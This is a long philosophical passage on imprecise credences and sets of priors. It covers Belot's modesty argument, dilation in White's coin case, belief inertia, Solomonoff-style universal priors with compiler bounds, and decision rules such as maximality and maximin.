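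Arbitrariness is less of a problem for values than for beliefs. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield note in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that it seems fine for our preferences to shift for arbitrary reasons. Parents don't need a principle that proves they should care more about their own children than about other people's. Similarly, an agent that cares more about simple worlds wouldn't have to show that those worlds are more likely.

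However, this interpretation no longer answers the original question. Ann and Ben don't disagree about the coin anymore, because they only care to different degrees about two groups of worlds. The interpretation also requires all possible worlds to exist, and an agent might want to know how plausible that is before accepting it. And it's hard to see why suffering should matter less in a world just because that world's laws take a longer program to describe.

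This interpretation does not guarantee a single measure either, since completeness is no more obviously required of what we care about than of what we believe. DiGiovanni observes that we can still reflect on which principles a measure of care should satisfy. Those principles may leave some comparisons open, in which case a set of measures would model the agent's values.

### Holding the whole set

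Clifton's own proposal is to accept exactly those comparisons on which all the admissible priors agree. This satisfies premise 4 directly and allows a pattern of judgement that no single prior can produce.

The agent that compared particles and forces, for example, couldn't rank a theory with three forces and 24 or 25 kinds of particle against the one with four forces and 17. But it finds the 24-particle theory likelier than the 25-particle one, because it is simpler. If the agent had judged the 25-particle theory exactly as likely as the four-force theory, it would have ranked the 24-particle theory above the four-force theory. It doesn't, so it didn't judge the 25-particle and four-force theories equally likely. DiGiovanni calls this "insensitivity to mild sweetening", and Builes and colleagues mention the same pattern as one motive for modelling beliefs with sets.

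An opponent can accept that imprecise agents judge like this but deny that they should. Carr thinks that an agent with a credence well away from 0 and 1 is already withholding judgement and doesn't need to do so a second time. The example therefore helps illustrate imprecision, but it won't persuade someone who already accepts completeness.

### Belot's argument from modesty

Belot (2013) makes a different argument, that precise Bayesians are irrational even if they have picked their prior well. In *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, Weatherson (2015) develops it into an argument for using sets of priors.

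An agent receives an endless sequence of zeros and ones and wants to know whether it is periodic, that is, one block repeated forever. The agent succeeds if its credence that the sequence is periodic eventually settles on the correct side of 1/2. The agent is open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some further data would raise this credence above 1/2 and other data would lower it below 1/2.

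Every open-minded agent fails on some sequences. We can show it repetitions until its credence rises above 1/2, then noise until its credence falls below 1/2, then repetitions of everything so far, and so on forever. Belot says that such a sequence "flummoxes" the agent. We can start this process after any finite string, so there are failures close to every success.

Belot makes this exact using topology. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite string has an extension that no sequence in the set starts with. A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. The sequences on which the agent's credence stays on one side of 1/2 from the hundredth step onwards form a nowhere dense set, because we can extend any finite string so that, after that step, the credence goes above 1/2 and then below it. The same is true for any other step. Every success belongs to one of these sets,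 so the successes form a meagre set.

Yet a precise Bayesian has to be certain of success. If probabilities are countably additive, a standard convergence theorem implies that the agent must assign probability 1 to its credence approaching 1 if the sequence is periodic and 0 if it isn't. Belot calls for modesty, which means giving one's own success a probability below 1. He proves that no precise prior is both open-minded and modest.

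How worrying this is depends on whether a meagre set should count as unlikely, and often it shouldn't. If we toss a fair coin forever, the share of heads approaches 1/2 with probability 1, but the sequences in which it does so form a meagre set. Belot's result shows that there are many ways to fail, in one mathematical sense of "many", but a precise Bayesian can reply that this doesn't make failure probable.

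Weatherson accepts the demand for modesty and shows that a set of distributions can meet it. He begins with an open-minded prior that gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to the periodic sequences, with more weight on shorter periods. After ten zeros, the credence that the sequence is periodic is above 99%. If the next bit is a one, that credence falls to about 0.1%. Weatherson then lists infinitely many sequences that flummox this prior. Each distribution in his set gives half its weight to the original prior and divides the other half among the listed sequences in a different way.

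The set as a whole succeeds only if, after some time, every distribution in it stays on the correct side of 1/2. This never happens if the actual sequence is on the list. At every stage, some distributions have put all their extra weight on listed sequences that the data have already ruled out. Those distributions now behave exactly like the original prior, and the actual sequence will flummox them. Every distribution gives the list a probability of 1/2, so each gives the set's failure a probability of at least 1/2. But the agent is still open-minded, because enough repetition rules out every sequence on the list.

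Each distribution still gives its own success a probability of 1. Weatherson distinguishes the agent from the distributions that represent it by comparing the agent to a parliament. It would be arrogant for one member to think that she alone should make the laws, but the parliament may reasonably think that it should make them. If the agent were merely undecided about which distribution to follow, all its options would be overconfident.

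Weatherson acknowledges that nobody rational would have this particular set of distributions. He wants only to prove that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible. The modesty can also disappear after three bits. If they are all the same, they rule out every listed sequence, and the set shrinks to the original prior, which gives its own success a probability of 1. Weatherson sketches a more complicated set that would keep some doubt for longer.

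Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, defends precise Bayesians in another way. He says Belot's argument has no force against those who don't require probabilities to add up over infinite lists. For example, suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.4 to zeros for ever, and 0.6 to zeros that change to ones at some unknown step, with probability zero that the change comes at any particular step. Any finite run of zeros at the start then has probability 1 under both hypotheses. Seeing zeros therefore favours neither, and the credence in zeros for ever stays at 0.4. If the zeros never end, the agent's credence in the true hypothesis never rises above 1/2. The agent gives this failure a probability of 0.4 from the start, so it is modest even though its credences are precise.

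Giving up countable additivity answers Belot, but defenders of a single prior can then no longer promise that evidence will bring different priors together, since the agent in the example can watch zeros for ever without learning anything. They also lose the continuity condition in Villegas's theorem. Elga denies that giving up countable additivity makes Bayesianism any more open to the charge of being too subjective. A Bayesian who keeps countable additivity and accepts Belot's standard of modesty still has a reason to prefer sets of priors.

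### Whether imprecision can be more accurate

In 2017 Schoenfield argued that imprecise credences can't be shown to be more accurate than precise ones, even sometimes, given two plausible conditions on a measure of accuracy. The first is that a belief's accuracy depends only on the belief and on what is true. The second is that no alternative to a precise, probabilistic credence is more accurate than it in every possible world. The argument matters if beliefs aim at accuracy, because we might then expect defenders of sets to show such an advantage.

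The Brier score helps show why. Suppose your credence in heads is the interval from 0 to 1, and so is your credence in tails. Because you treat both outcomes the same, your penalty must be the same whichever comes up. A credence of 1/2 has a penalty of 0.25 either way. If the interval's penalty were lower than 0.25, the interval would be more accurate than 1/2 in every case, which the second condition rules out. If it were higher, the interval would be less accurate in every case, so nobody who cared about accuracy should adopt it. The only other possibility is 0.25, which makes the interval exactly as accurate as 1/2.

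An agent concerned only with accuracy would then have no reason to prefer 1/2 to the interval, even if it knew that the coin was fair. This is awkward for the whole approach, since matching your credence to a known chance is one of the least controversial principles of rationality. Konek has proposed measures that do favour imprecision, but he gives up the second condition. Builes and colleagues object that an agent who values accuracy in Konek's way should sometimes not match its credences to known chances.

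They also consider giving an imprecise belief a set of scores, one for each distribution, and calling one belief more accurate than another only if all its scores are better. This makes things worse. In their example, Delia's evidence supports a credence of 0.1 that there is intelligent life on other planets, but she would enjoy believing in it. She moves to the interval from 0 to 1, which isn't less accurate by this standard because it contains 0.1. Then she moves to 0.9, which isn't less accurate than the interval, so she ends up confident that there is intelligent life on other planets without any new evidence.

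Builes and colleagues prefer to measure accuracy by guesses, an approach that Horowitz (2026) develops in *Guesswork*. On this approach, credences are accurate to the extent that they license true guesses when you must choose between two propositions. If you are 75% confident that the way home is to the left, you should guess "left", and being right counts in favour of your accuracy. With imprecise credences, you may make either guess unless every distribution in your set favours the same one.

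This approach rules out Delia's first step. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.4 and you have to guess between rain and heads on a fair coin. You should guess heads. If you widened your credence to the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, you would also be allowed to guess rain, which you currently think is less likely. Widening any precise credence without evidence only allows additional guesses that look no better to you and sometimes look worse.

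It doesn't forbid the opposite move, narrowing a credence without evidence. If your credence is the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, you can narrow it to 0.4. Every guess that 0.4 allows was already open to you, and you didn't think any of them was less likely to be true than its alternative. Builes and colleagues imagine a "superbaby" that enters the world with an imprecise prior about whether its senses are reliable. It may adopt a fairly high credence that they are, and so avoid being a sceptic for life.

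This result counts against premise 4. An ideal agent that starts with the whole set may switch to Ann's prior without any new evidence, and it has no reason based on accuracy not to. Builes and colleagues expect many people to find that hard to accept. They consider letting agents decline to guess, which might give imprecise agents a reason to stay imprecise. But if you could decline, you would probably do so when asked to guess between snow in New York in July and snow there in September, since both are so unlikely. Your guesses would then no longer show which you thought likelier, and you would have no reason based on accuracy to keep your own precise credences instead of slightly different ones. A defence of premise 4 will therefore probably need a reason that isn't based on accuracy, such as Clifton's view that we shouldn't hold beliefs for which we can give no reason.

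### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White objects to how imprecise credences respond to new evidence. Suppose you have no idea whether a proposition P is true, but White knows. He writes "P" on one side of a fair coin and "not P" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then tosses it, and it lands with "P" facing up.

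Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 1/2. Let your credence in P range from 0.2 to 0.8, and take a distribution in your set that gives P a probability of x. The coin shows "P" if P is true and it lands heads, or if P is false and it lands tails. The total probability of this is x/2 + (1 − x)/2, which is 1/2. The first case has a probability of x/2, so:

p(heads | "P" is up) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x

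If the coin had shown "not P", the probability of heads would have been 1 − x. Three of the distributions in your set therefore give these probabilities:

| Probability of P | Heads before you look | Heads if "P" is up | Heads if "not P" is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Whichever side you see, your credence in heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8. This is called dilation. White finds it absurd, because you know the coin is fair and seem to have learned nothing about how it landed. You also knew in advance that you would end up with this interval, so it seems you should have had it already.

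Joyce replies that you have learned something about how the coin landed. If P is probably false, then seeing "P" suggests that you are looking at the false side, which is tails. If P is probably true, it suggests heads. Because you have no settled view about P, you have none about which outcome this evidence favors. Your new state also depends on which side you saw. The distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.2 after "P" gives it 0.8 after "not P", although the two intervals are identical. In every row of the table, the two later probabilities average to 1/2, so each distribution in the set is consistent over time.

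This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. But it's still odd that looking at a fair coin can make your opinion about it so much less definite, when someone who began with a credence of 1/2 in P would have stayed at 1/2.

Joyce's answer also fits badly with the argument from modesty, because it follows each distribution separately, as if each were a complete opinion you might hold. Seamus Bradley, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on imprecise probabilities, argues in effect that the best replies to White are available only if we see an imprecise agent as undecided between the distributions in its set. Weatherson has to reject that view of the agent, because his reply to Belot depends on treating the agent as distinct from the individual distributions. He accepts that this leaves him with more work to do on dilation, which he doesn't attempt.

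## Whether the set of priors is itself arbitrary

If an agent has no reason to prefer a credence of 0.55 to 0.54 or 0.56, defenders of imprecision suggest a range, perhaps from 0.45 to 0.65. But the agent may have no better reason to start the range at 0.45 instead of 0.42, or to end it at 0.65 instead of 0.66, in which case it has replaced one arbitrary number with two. If this objection succeeds, premise 4 of Clifton's argument, which forbids distinctions that the agent's principles don't support, rules out the set as well as the single prior.

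Carr makes the objection with her toothpaste example, in which the evidence requires a credence ranging from 0.2 to 0.8 that the next object from the bag will be toothpaste. She asks what could make that interval right and the interval from 0.2 to 0.80001 wrong, when the evidence was supposed to be too unclear to support exact numbers. She notes that Walley more or less conceded the point in 1991, when he accepted that an interval requires the same kind of precise discrimination as ordinary Bayesianism if it completely describes someone's beliefs.

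One answer is that both intervals are permissible. Carr replies that a precise Bayesian can likewise say that 0.44 and 0.78 are both permissible, so arbitrariness no longer counts against precision. This answer also requires a boundary between the permissible intervals and the others. Permitting every set would avoid this, but it would also permit sets with only one member, which are precise credences.

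### What the ends of an interval commit an agent to

An interval can be less arbitrary than a single number, even though it takes two numbers to write down. Suppose an agent's principles don't settle whether a claim is more or less likely than winning a lottery when the chance of winning is between 45% and 65%, and the ends of that range are unclear by 3 points either way. If the agent has a credence of 0.55, it compares the claim with every lottery in the range, mostly without support from its principles. If it has the interval from 0.45 to 0.65 instead, it compares the claim with none of them, and can go wrong only about lotteries within 3 points of either end.

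DiGiovanni defends intervals by distinguishing two kinds of arbitrariness. An agent's beliefs are arbitrary if it sets its credences by making choices that go beyond the principles it endorses, such as Occam's razor. The exact numbers used to represent a vague belief can also be arbitrary, just as 10,000 would be an arbitrary minimum number of grains in a definition of "heap". DiGiovanni thinks the ends of an interval are usually arbitrary only in this second way.

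On his account, the interval from 0.45 to 0.65 means that the agent is undecided whether the claim is more likely than its negation, and that it would take stronger evidence to turn the agent against the claim than in favour of it. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is 1.22 times as likely if the claim is true raises the bottom of the interval to 1/2, and evidence that is 1.86 times as likely if the claim is false lowers the top to 1/2. For the interval from 0.42 to 0.66, the figures are 1.38 and 1.94. Both facts about the agent still hold, so the choice between the two intervals is a matter of notation.

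But DiGiovanni also mentions the interval from 0.5 to 0.7. With that interval, every distribution gives the claim a probability of at least 1/2, so the agent judges the claim at least as likely as its negation. Moving the lower end from 0.45 to 0.5 therefore changes what the agent believes. The distinction protects an agent's judgement only if every reasonable way of drawing the boundary leads to that judgement.

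### How much support a prior needs

DiGiovanni's defence also assumes that the agent's principles determine which priors belong in the set, except in borderline cases. A critic can ask how much support a prior needs to be included. Perhaps the agent excludes the prior on which the sun will suddenly stop rising because it finds that hypothesis needlessly complicated. That judgement rests on intuition, as does a faint inclination to say 0.55 instead of 0.5.

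DiGiovanni admits that his standard isn't objective and that the weights of different principles are fuzzy. He replies that we have only intuition to rely on when choosing basic principles, whereas a hunch about a matter of fact deserves weight only if we have some reason to think it tracks the facts. This is a good reason to trust Occam's razor more than a guess about the distant future.

It doesn't help with the example of particles and forces, where the agent was sure only that a force adds more complexity than 5 particles and less than 10. Someone else might feel a slight pull towards 7. The intuition that excludes 4 and the one that favours 7 concern the same basic principle, so they can differ only in strength. DiGiovanni says that a principle of suspending judgement outweighs very weak reasons, but the agent then needs to know how weak a reason must be before it stops counting. Someone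 who counts fairly weak reasons will have a small set of priors, and someone who acts on every inclination may end up with only one.

He rightly points out that none of this is a positive argument for precision. But it means the size of the set depends partly on how much the agent values caution, and Clifton's four premises don't determine how cautious to be.

### Vague boundaries

A set has exact members, so it may not be able to model a vague belief. Rinard (2017) argues in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* that no set can. She considers a row of coins with every possible bias towards heads and asks, for each coin, whether you are more confident that it will land heads than that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. You clearly are if the coin has a bias of 0.7, and clearly aren't if it never lands heads. If your credence is precise, the answer must change at an exact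 point in between, but Rinard thinks that even a perfectly rational agent may not have such a point.

Using a set replaces this point with the two ends of an interval. If the upper end is 0.0001, you are definitely more confident in heads for all coins with a higher bias and no others. Rinard finds this boundary as arbitrary as the first. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness because it concerns the boundary between clear and borderline cases.

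She considers several ways to avoid it:

- We could add borderline cases of being a borderline case, and so on for ever. There would still be an exact boundary between the coins that are borderline at some level and those that are clear at every level.
- We could let "you are more confident in heads" be true to some degree between 0 and 1. There would be an exact boundary between the coins for which it is true to degree 1 and the rest.
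- We could say that for some coins you are neither more confident, less confident nor equally confident. There would be an exact boundary where "more confident" stops being true.

Clifton's incomplete comparisons are of this last kind. Rinard considers lists of categories in which each category settles whether "more confident" is as true as it could be. She concludes that we can avoid exact boundaries only by accepting that no such list classifies every coin correctly. It follows that no description of someone's beliefs can be both completely accurate and as specific as possible. She doesn't claim to have fully defended this principle. She proposes using sets and intervals as partial descriptions, which can be accurate because they leave some things out.

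*Vagueness and imprecise credence* (2019) instead attributes the imprecision to vagueness in the word "credence". It proposes that a sentence about your credence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making that word exact, and claims that this approach can accommodate vague boundaries better than sets can. Rinard's objection applies to any list of acceptable meanings with an exact boundary, so "acceptable" presumably has to be vague too for the approach to work.

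Clifton thinks that even an ideal agent's judgements of simplicity may be vague. He compares a cutoff between 26 and 27 kinds of particle to the claim that a heap needs at least 1,000,026 grains. Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove this kind of vagueness. An ideal agent knows all logical truths, but these don't settle the smallest number of grains that makes a heap.

Suppose we ask the ideal agent about 40 kinds of particle, then 39, then 38, and so on. At some number it will stop answering that the first theory is more complex, so its answers have an exact cutoff. But answering is an act, and the agent can change its answer at that number without its beliefs changing at exactly that point. An ideal agent can therefore have vague beliefs even though its actions have exact cutoffs.

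The representation theorem behind sets assumes that the agent either makes a given comparison or doesn't. If that is sometimes vague, the set only approximates the agent's beliefs. A precise Bayesian could say that a single probability such as 0.55 is an approximation too. But it is a worse one for an agent that is clearly undecided about how the proposition compares with a lottery with a 50% chance of winning, because it implies a definite comparison that the agent doesn't make.

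### Including every admissible prior

An agent might avoid choosing any boundary by including every prior that its principles allow. If its only principle is to use a universal prior, its set contains the priors of all universal machines. The agent then doesn't need a reference machine or a cut-off, but it has almost no opinions.

For any data x and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, say 0.3, we can adapt the machine that checks for ten zeros. When it doesn't find them, the new machine prints x and then uses later bits of the program as coin tosses to print a one with probability 0.3 and a zero with probability 0.7. After x, the probability of a one is then within 0.001 of 0.3, and checking for more zeros brings it as close to 0.3 as we like. No universal prior gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because every universal machine has some programs that print a one after x and others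 that print a zero.

There are only countably many machines, so their predictions come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1 but don't include all of them. If the agent also includes weighted averages of its priors, its credence that the next bit is a one fills the whole open interval from 0 to 1.

After any finite amount of data, even a million zeros in a row, the agent still does not judge another zero likelier than a one. It does keep judgements such as "four more zeros are likelier than five more", which hold because five zeros in a row include the first four.

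### Belief inertia

Joyce had found the same effect with a coin about whose bias you know nothing. A common family of priors, the beta distributions, treats you as if you had already seen a heads and b tails, where a and b can be any positive numbers. After h heads in n real tosses, your credence in another head is

(a + h) / (a + b + n)

The prior with a and b both equal to 1 is Huemer's even spread over chances. If 1,000 tosses give 500 heads, the even spread gives the next head a probability of 1/2, but a prior with a = 9,400 and b = 600 gives it 0.9. Other choices of a and b give every other value between 0 and 1. If your set contains all these priors, your credence in heads is the whole interval from 0 to 1 both before and after the tosses. This is called belief inertia, and it happens even though the tosses move the individual priors towards 1/2.

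Joyce accepts this result. He says that to learn from data you need prior views about how the data should change your opinions, and that someone who knows nothing about the coin has no such views. For people who don't want to accept the result, he suggests excluding priors that rule out some range of biases or start with a credence too close to 0 or 1.

Vallinder proves that these restrictions aren't enough. Suppose you allow only priors with a starting credence between 0.2 and 0.8. The prior with a = 7,750 and b = 2,250 starts at 0.775 and falls only to 0.75 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Whatever the data, for every value between 0.2 and 0.8, some prior that passes both of Joyce's tests ends up at that value, so your credence can't become narrower than it was at the start.

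Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of a to b instead, and says that learning would then be possible. But this again limits only the starting credence. If a can be up to four times b, the set includes a prior with a = 4,000,000 and b = 1,000,000, which still gives a credence of almost exactly 0.8 after the 1,000 tosses. We need to limit the total, a + b, which determines how slowly a prior responds to evidence, but someone has to choose that limit. If it is 100, every credence in the set is between 0.45 and 0.55 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, and between 0.495 and 0.505 after 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses.

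### Inertia about everything

Vallinder argues that this inability to learn extends beyond the artificial case of the coin to almost every belief of an agent that follows Joyce's reasoning. On that reasoning, the agent's set must contain all the credence functions that are compatible with its evidence. So before the agent has any evidence, the set contains every function that meets a few weak conditions, such as matching known chances and not assigning certainty to anything that might be false.

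These conditions mostly govern what the agent should believe if it learns something. They don't limit its initial credence in a proposition like "the next raven will be black", which therefore ranges from 0 to 1. The agent could narrow this range by learning the event's chance, but an agent that has every prior can't infer the chance from observed frequencies. It could look for physical symmetries, as with a well-made coin, but it would first have to know that the coin's size and the time of day make no difference. It could ask an expert, but it starts with no opinion about who the experts are. So its credence in any proposition ranges from 0 to 1 unless its evidence logically proves or refutes that proposition.

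In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard also rejects the view that an agent without evidence should have a credence ranging from 0 to 1. She argues that such a credence conflicts with plausible comparisons of confidence and, in some cases, makes learning from experience impossible. For example, an agent with this credence in rain can't judge rain less likely than winning a lottery with a 99.9% chance of winning.

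DiGiovanni and Clifton have an answer that Joyce can't give, because they ask the agent not to go beyond its principles, whereas Joyce asks it not to go beyond its evidence. If Occam's razor is one of those principles, the agent can exclude a prior for giving too much weight to a needlessly complicated hypothesis, even before it has any evidence. This avoids Vallinder's conclusion if the razor excludes enough priors, but a version that allows every universal machine doesn't exclude enough.

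*Discarding priors that predict badly.* The agent could instead change how it updates, by dropping any prior that gave the new evidence a probability below some threshold. Vallinder objects that the result depends on the order of the evidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and a prior gives A a probability of 0.25, B a probability of 0.5, and A a probability of 0.45 given B. The prior survives if the agent learns B and then A, but not if it learns A first. Vallinder finds it more promising to give each prior a weight that grows when the prior predicts well. In the coin example, this would quickly reduce the influence of the stubborn priors, because they gave an even split of heads and tails an extremely low probability.

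Neither method works with universal machines. A machine biased towards printing a million zeros followed by ones gives a million zeros a probability above 0.999. An ordinary machine might give them a probability of only about 1/8, most of it from the 3-bit program that prints zeros for ever. After a million zeros, a threshold of 1/2 would eliminate the ordinary machine and keep the biased one, which predicts that ones come next. Weights would also shift towards the biased machine. The agent could prevent this by giving that machine a very low initial weight, but would then need a principle for weighting machines.

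Vallinder's other suggestion is to let the agent choose any set that contains only compatible priors, without requiring it to contain all of them. Some people would then have wide sets and others narrow ones, as a matter of "epistemic taste". This makes learning possible, but it also allows an agent to have a very narrow set, and perhaps a single prior. Vallinder accepts that the imprecise view then has much less of an advantage over ordinary subjective Bayesianism.

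### Limiting the length of compilers

Between a single machine and all of them, an agent could admit the machines that are close to a reference machine U. Suppose it admits a machine V only if U and V can each imitate the other with a compiler of at most k bits. By the invariance theorem, V's prior Q then gives each string a probability within a factor of 2^k of the one that U's prior P gives it. The odds of a one against a zero are a ratio of two such probabilities, so they can differ by that factor twice:

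2^(−2k) × P(x1)/P(x0) ≤ Q(x1)/Q(x0) ≤ 2^(2k) × P(x1)/P(x0)

Suppose the reference machine puts the odds that the next bit is a one at 2^(−20), or about one to a million. If k is 5, the odds on the other machines are between 2^(−30) and 2^(−10), or about one to a billion and one to a thousand. The agent is still confident that the next bit is a zero. If k is 10, the odds range from 2^(−40) to even, and if k is 15, a one could be up to 1,024 times as likely as a zero. These are outer limits, and the machines in the set might not differ that much.

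An agent with this set can learn. Suppose the data are all zeros and the reference machine has a 3-bit program that prints zeros for ever. The reference machine gives every run of zeros a probability of at least 1/8, so every machine in the set gives it at least 2^(−k)/8. The strings 1, 01, 001 and so on exclude each other, so their probabilities on the reference machine can't add up to more than 1. At most 2^(2k+3) of them can therefore have a probability of 2^(−(2k+3)) or more on that machine. At all the remaining steps, every machine in the set gives a zero a higher probability than a one.

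If k is 5, there are at most 8,192 steps at which any machine in the set can disagree, and if k is 10, there are at most about 8.4 million. Each extra bit multiplies the limit by four, and there is no limit for the set of all universal machines. So a finite k solves the problem of belief inertia, as the limit on a + b did for the coin.

But Solomonoff's theory doesn't determine k. With k at 0, the agent has only the reference machine's prior, and as k grows, the set eventually includes the prior of any universal machine we name. If the reference machine's odds of a one against a zero are 2^(−200), every k below 100 leads the agent to judge a zero likelier, so the agent can leave k vague. If the odds are 2^(−20), the agent has to know whether k is nearer 5 or 15. DiGiovanni's distinction therefore works well for predictions with overwhelming support and badly for closer ones.

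The choice of reference machine matters as well. Suppose one agent uses an ordinary machine as its reference, and another uses the same machine modified to flip every bit of output after the tenth. For any k, the two sets are mirror images, since flipping outputs leaves the compilers the same length. After ten zeros, the agents may make opposite predictions about the next bit, though both may be undecided if k is large enough for each set to contain the other agent's reference machine. If k is smaller, each agent's choice of reference machine has excluded the other's from its set.

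### One correct set

Someone could deny that the boundary of the set is a matter of choice. Seamus Bradley defends imprecise impermissivism, the view that any body of evidence fixes exactly one correct state of belief, which may be imprecise. In the coin example, Ann and Ben would both be wrong to hold a single prior, and a range like Cleo's might be the only rational response. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* lists this as one of three ways to explain why reasonable people seem to disagree on the same evidence. The others are that their evidence actually differs, or that one of them has made a mistake.

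Castro and Hart (2019), in *The imprecise impermissivist's dilemma*, criticise the claim that if several attitudes each seem permissible, the agent must instead adopt one broad attitude that includes them all. One difficulty is that Ann and Ben both seemed reasonable at first, but the claim implies that neither is.

Carr raises a related question about what it means for a prior to be in the set. Joyce describes the members as compatible with the evidence, but he can't mean that it would be rational to adopt one of them, because each is precise. Clifton's argument avoids this problem because it concerns only whether each prior is admissible by itself. Under Premise 4, the agent may not rely on one admissible prior and ignore the rest.

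Vallinder doubts that evidence supports a unique imprecise credence any more than a unique precise one. If 0.55 is too precise, so is the interval from 0.549 to 0.551, and we would need a theory of how much precision is too much. One could reply that some sets of priors are simply rational and others aren't, as many precise Bayesians say about single priors. Vallinder answers that this reply is open to the criticisms Joyce made of precise objective Bayesians, and that its defenders should at least show that their rational sets avoid widespread inertia.

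In Solomonoff's theory, a principle that picked out exactly one reference machine would also pick out a single prior, so the agent would need a further reason to include the neighbouring machines. Defining the set without a centre, as a group of machines with short compilers between them, wouldn't help, because flipping every machine's outputs would give another group that fits the definition equally well.

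### Keeping only what every machine agrees on

The 2026 debate *Realism about the external world* counts only machine-independent predictions, a rule that doesn't require an exact boundary. The rule comes from Algorithmic Idealism, a theory on which reality consists of the successive states of observers and a universal prior gives the chance of each next state. The theory treats these probabilities as objective chances rather than anyone's credences, but an agent could adopt a similar rule for its beliefs.

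One defense of the rule is that universal priors are close to one another. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is about 400 million times as likely as a fair coin to produce a run of 1,000 heads, and the ratio keeps growing with longer runs. By contrast, the probabilities that two universal machines assign to a string never differ by more than a fixed factor, however long the string is. The theory therefore makes predictions mainly about observers whose states contain a lot of information.

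It doesn't specify how much information is enough. In the debate, this is compared to perturbation theory in physics, an approximation method that works when some quantity, such as the strength of a force, is small. Physicists know how to use the method without an exact definition of "small". Similarly, DiGiovanni thinks a vague boundary can still be useful.

The comparison is weak because physicists can measure the strength of a force. Whether a string is long enough depends on the compilers between the machines we are comparing, and for any string, some universal machines have compilers much longer than it. If the rule covers all of these machines, an agent that follows it has the same set of priors as before, and its credence about the next bit still ranges from 0 to 1. In the debate, the machine must stay fixed as the data grow, but that guarantees agreement only in the long run. Under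 the theory, people who want a prediction should pick one universal prior well in advance and update it. To get a definite answer from agreement among the machines instead, they would have to exclude those with very long compilers, which requires choosing a k.

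## Choosing with a set of priors, and whether sure-loss arguments restore a single one

An agent with a set of priors can't simply maximise expected utility, because an act may have a different expected utility under each distribution in the set. Suppose an act gains 10 if a hypothesis H is true and loses 10 if it is false. If H has probability p, the act's expected value is 20p − 10. For an agent whose credence in H ranges from 0.45 to 0.65, the act's expected value runs from −1 to 3, while doing nothing is worth 0.

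### Three rules for choosing

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares three rules for an agent in this position:

- *Maximality* permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.
- *E-admissibility*, which goes back to Levi, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution.
- *Maximin expected utility* finds the lowest expected utility of each option across the set, and requires the option for which this figure is highest.

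Maximality and E-admissibility permit both the act and doing nothing. Maximin requires doing nothing, because the act's lowest expected value is −1.

Maximality and E-admissibility always permit the same choices when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose the agent has to bet 10 on H, bet 10 against H, or pay 0.5 to stay out. Maximality permits paying, because each bet is worse than paying under some distribution. Betting on H is worse if p is 0.45, and betting against H is worse if p is 0.65. E-admissibility excludes paying, because one of the bets is worth at least 0 whatever p is, so paying is never the best option. Maximin requires paying, because the lowest expected values of the two bets are −1 and −3. If the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, all three rules exclude paying, because the toss has an expected value of 0 under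 every distribution.

Mogensen still finds maximality at least as plausible as its rivals, partly because we can't derive E-admissibility from preferences between pairs of options. E-admissibility permits the agent to pay 0.5 if the only alternative is betting on H, or if the only alternative is betting against H, but not if both bets are available. He also thinks that maximality, unlike E-admissibility, permits the common preferences about the urn of red, blue and yellow marbles. But this isn't a clear advantage, because each of those choices is between two bets, and both rules permit the same choices in such cases.

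If the original act also pays a bonus of 0.5 whatever happens, its expected value ranges from −0.5 to 3.5, so under maximality the agent still can't rank it against doing nothing. Only a bonus of more than 1 would make it prefer the act. This is the same insensitivity to mild sweetening shown by the agent that compared particles and forces. When all three options are available, maximality excludes the original act, because the act with the bonus is better under every distribution, but it still permits doing nothing. An agent that was indifferent between the original act and doing nothing would instead choose the act with the bonus over both.

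Maximin ranks every pair of options, so it produces complete preferences from incomplete beliefs. Mogensen objects that rationality surely doesn't require such pessimism. The rule can also make an agent pay to avoid information. Suppose a bet wins 10 if a fair coin lands heads and loses 8 if it lands tails, so its expected value is 1. With White's painted coin, looking at the side that is up spreads the agent's credence in heads to the interval 0.2 to 0.8, and the bet's lowest expected value falls to −4.4. The agent would accept the bet before looking and refuse it afterwards, whichever side it saw, so it would pay almost 1 to avoid looking. Mogensen cites a proof by Seamus Bradley and Steele that maximin can require this kind of payment where maximality only permits it.

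### A route to maximin from one universal prior

Wyeth and Hutter arrive at maximin by treating the missing probability of a universal prior as ignorance. In the earlier example, the agent gave a zero a probability of 8/11 and a one 2/11, which left 1/11 unassigned. Suppose a zero is worth 10 to this agent and a one is worth 4. Wyeth and Hutter calculate its expected utility with a Choquet integral, which adds up the probabilities that the utility u reaches each level b:

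∫ ν(u ≥ b) db

Here ν is the agent's prior, and the integral runs from zero upwards. The agent is sure to get at least 4, which contributes 4. The payoff is 10 rather than 4 only if the next bit is a zero, which contributes 6 × 8/11. The total is 92/11, or about 8.4.

We get the same number from a set of distributions. If the missing 1/11 could go to either bit, in the worst case all of it goes to a one, and the expected utility is 10 × 8/11 + 4 × 3/11 = 92/11. Wyeth and Hutter use a theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler to show that the two calculations agree for all bounded utilities, so an agent that maximises the integral is following maximin.

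If the missing probability instead meant death, and death had utility 0, the expected utility would be 88/11, or 8. AIXI's usual formula fits both interpretations when the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation is then no better than death. When the lowest possible reward is above zero, the interpretations can lead to different choices.

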